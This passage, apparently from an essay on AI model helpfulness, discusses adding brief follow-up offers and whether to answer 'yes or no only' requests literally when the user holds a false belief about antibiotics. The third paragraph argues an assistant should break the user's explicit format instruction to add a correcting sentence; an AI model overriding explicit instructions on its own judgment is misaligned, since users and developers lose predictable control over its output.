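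"Explain inflation" has no literal answer, so the assistant must first decide what counts as the minimum. A short explanation that prices are rising in general, so money buys less, would suit most users. Whether a paragraph on mortgages would help depends on the user's purpose, and it would take a while to read. The assistant could end with one sentence offering to explain how inflation affects mortgages or savings, instead of including that paragraph or asking a question. A pupil can ignore the offer, and someone choosing a mortgage learns that there is more to ask. The offer is useful because it names specific topics, unlike the generic offers of help that Harfi and colleagues counted as failures.

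The tests give the same results for the last request as for the original antibiotics question because none of them depends on the instruction. "Answer yes or no only" is strong evidence that the user doesn't want additions, and the assistant should normally obey it. The instruction also makes leaving them out less misleading. A customer who demands a yes or no can't conclude from "no" that there is no iced coffee, because she has told the bartender not to mention it.

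But this doesn't help with the antibiotics, because the user believed that they work on colds before she asked, and "no" would leave that belief in place however she interprets the assistant's silence. The assistant should break the instruction and add one short sentence, because reading it takes her a few seconds, while a one-word answer could lead her to take a longer course of tablets that won't help. If another program will read the reply and can accept only "yes" or "no", even one extra sentence could make it fail, so its developers would have to give the assistant another way to report a false assumption.
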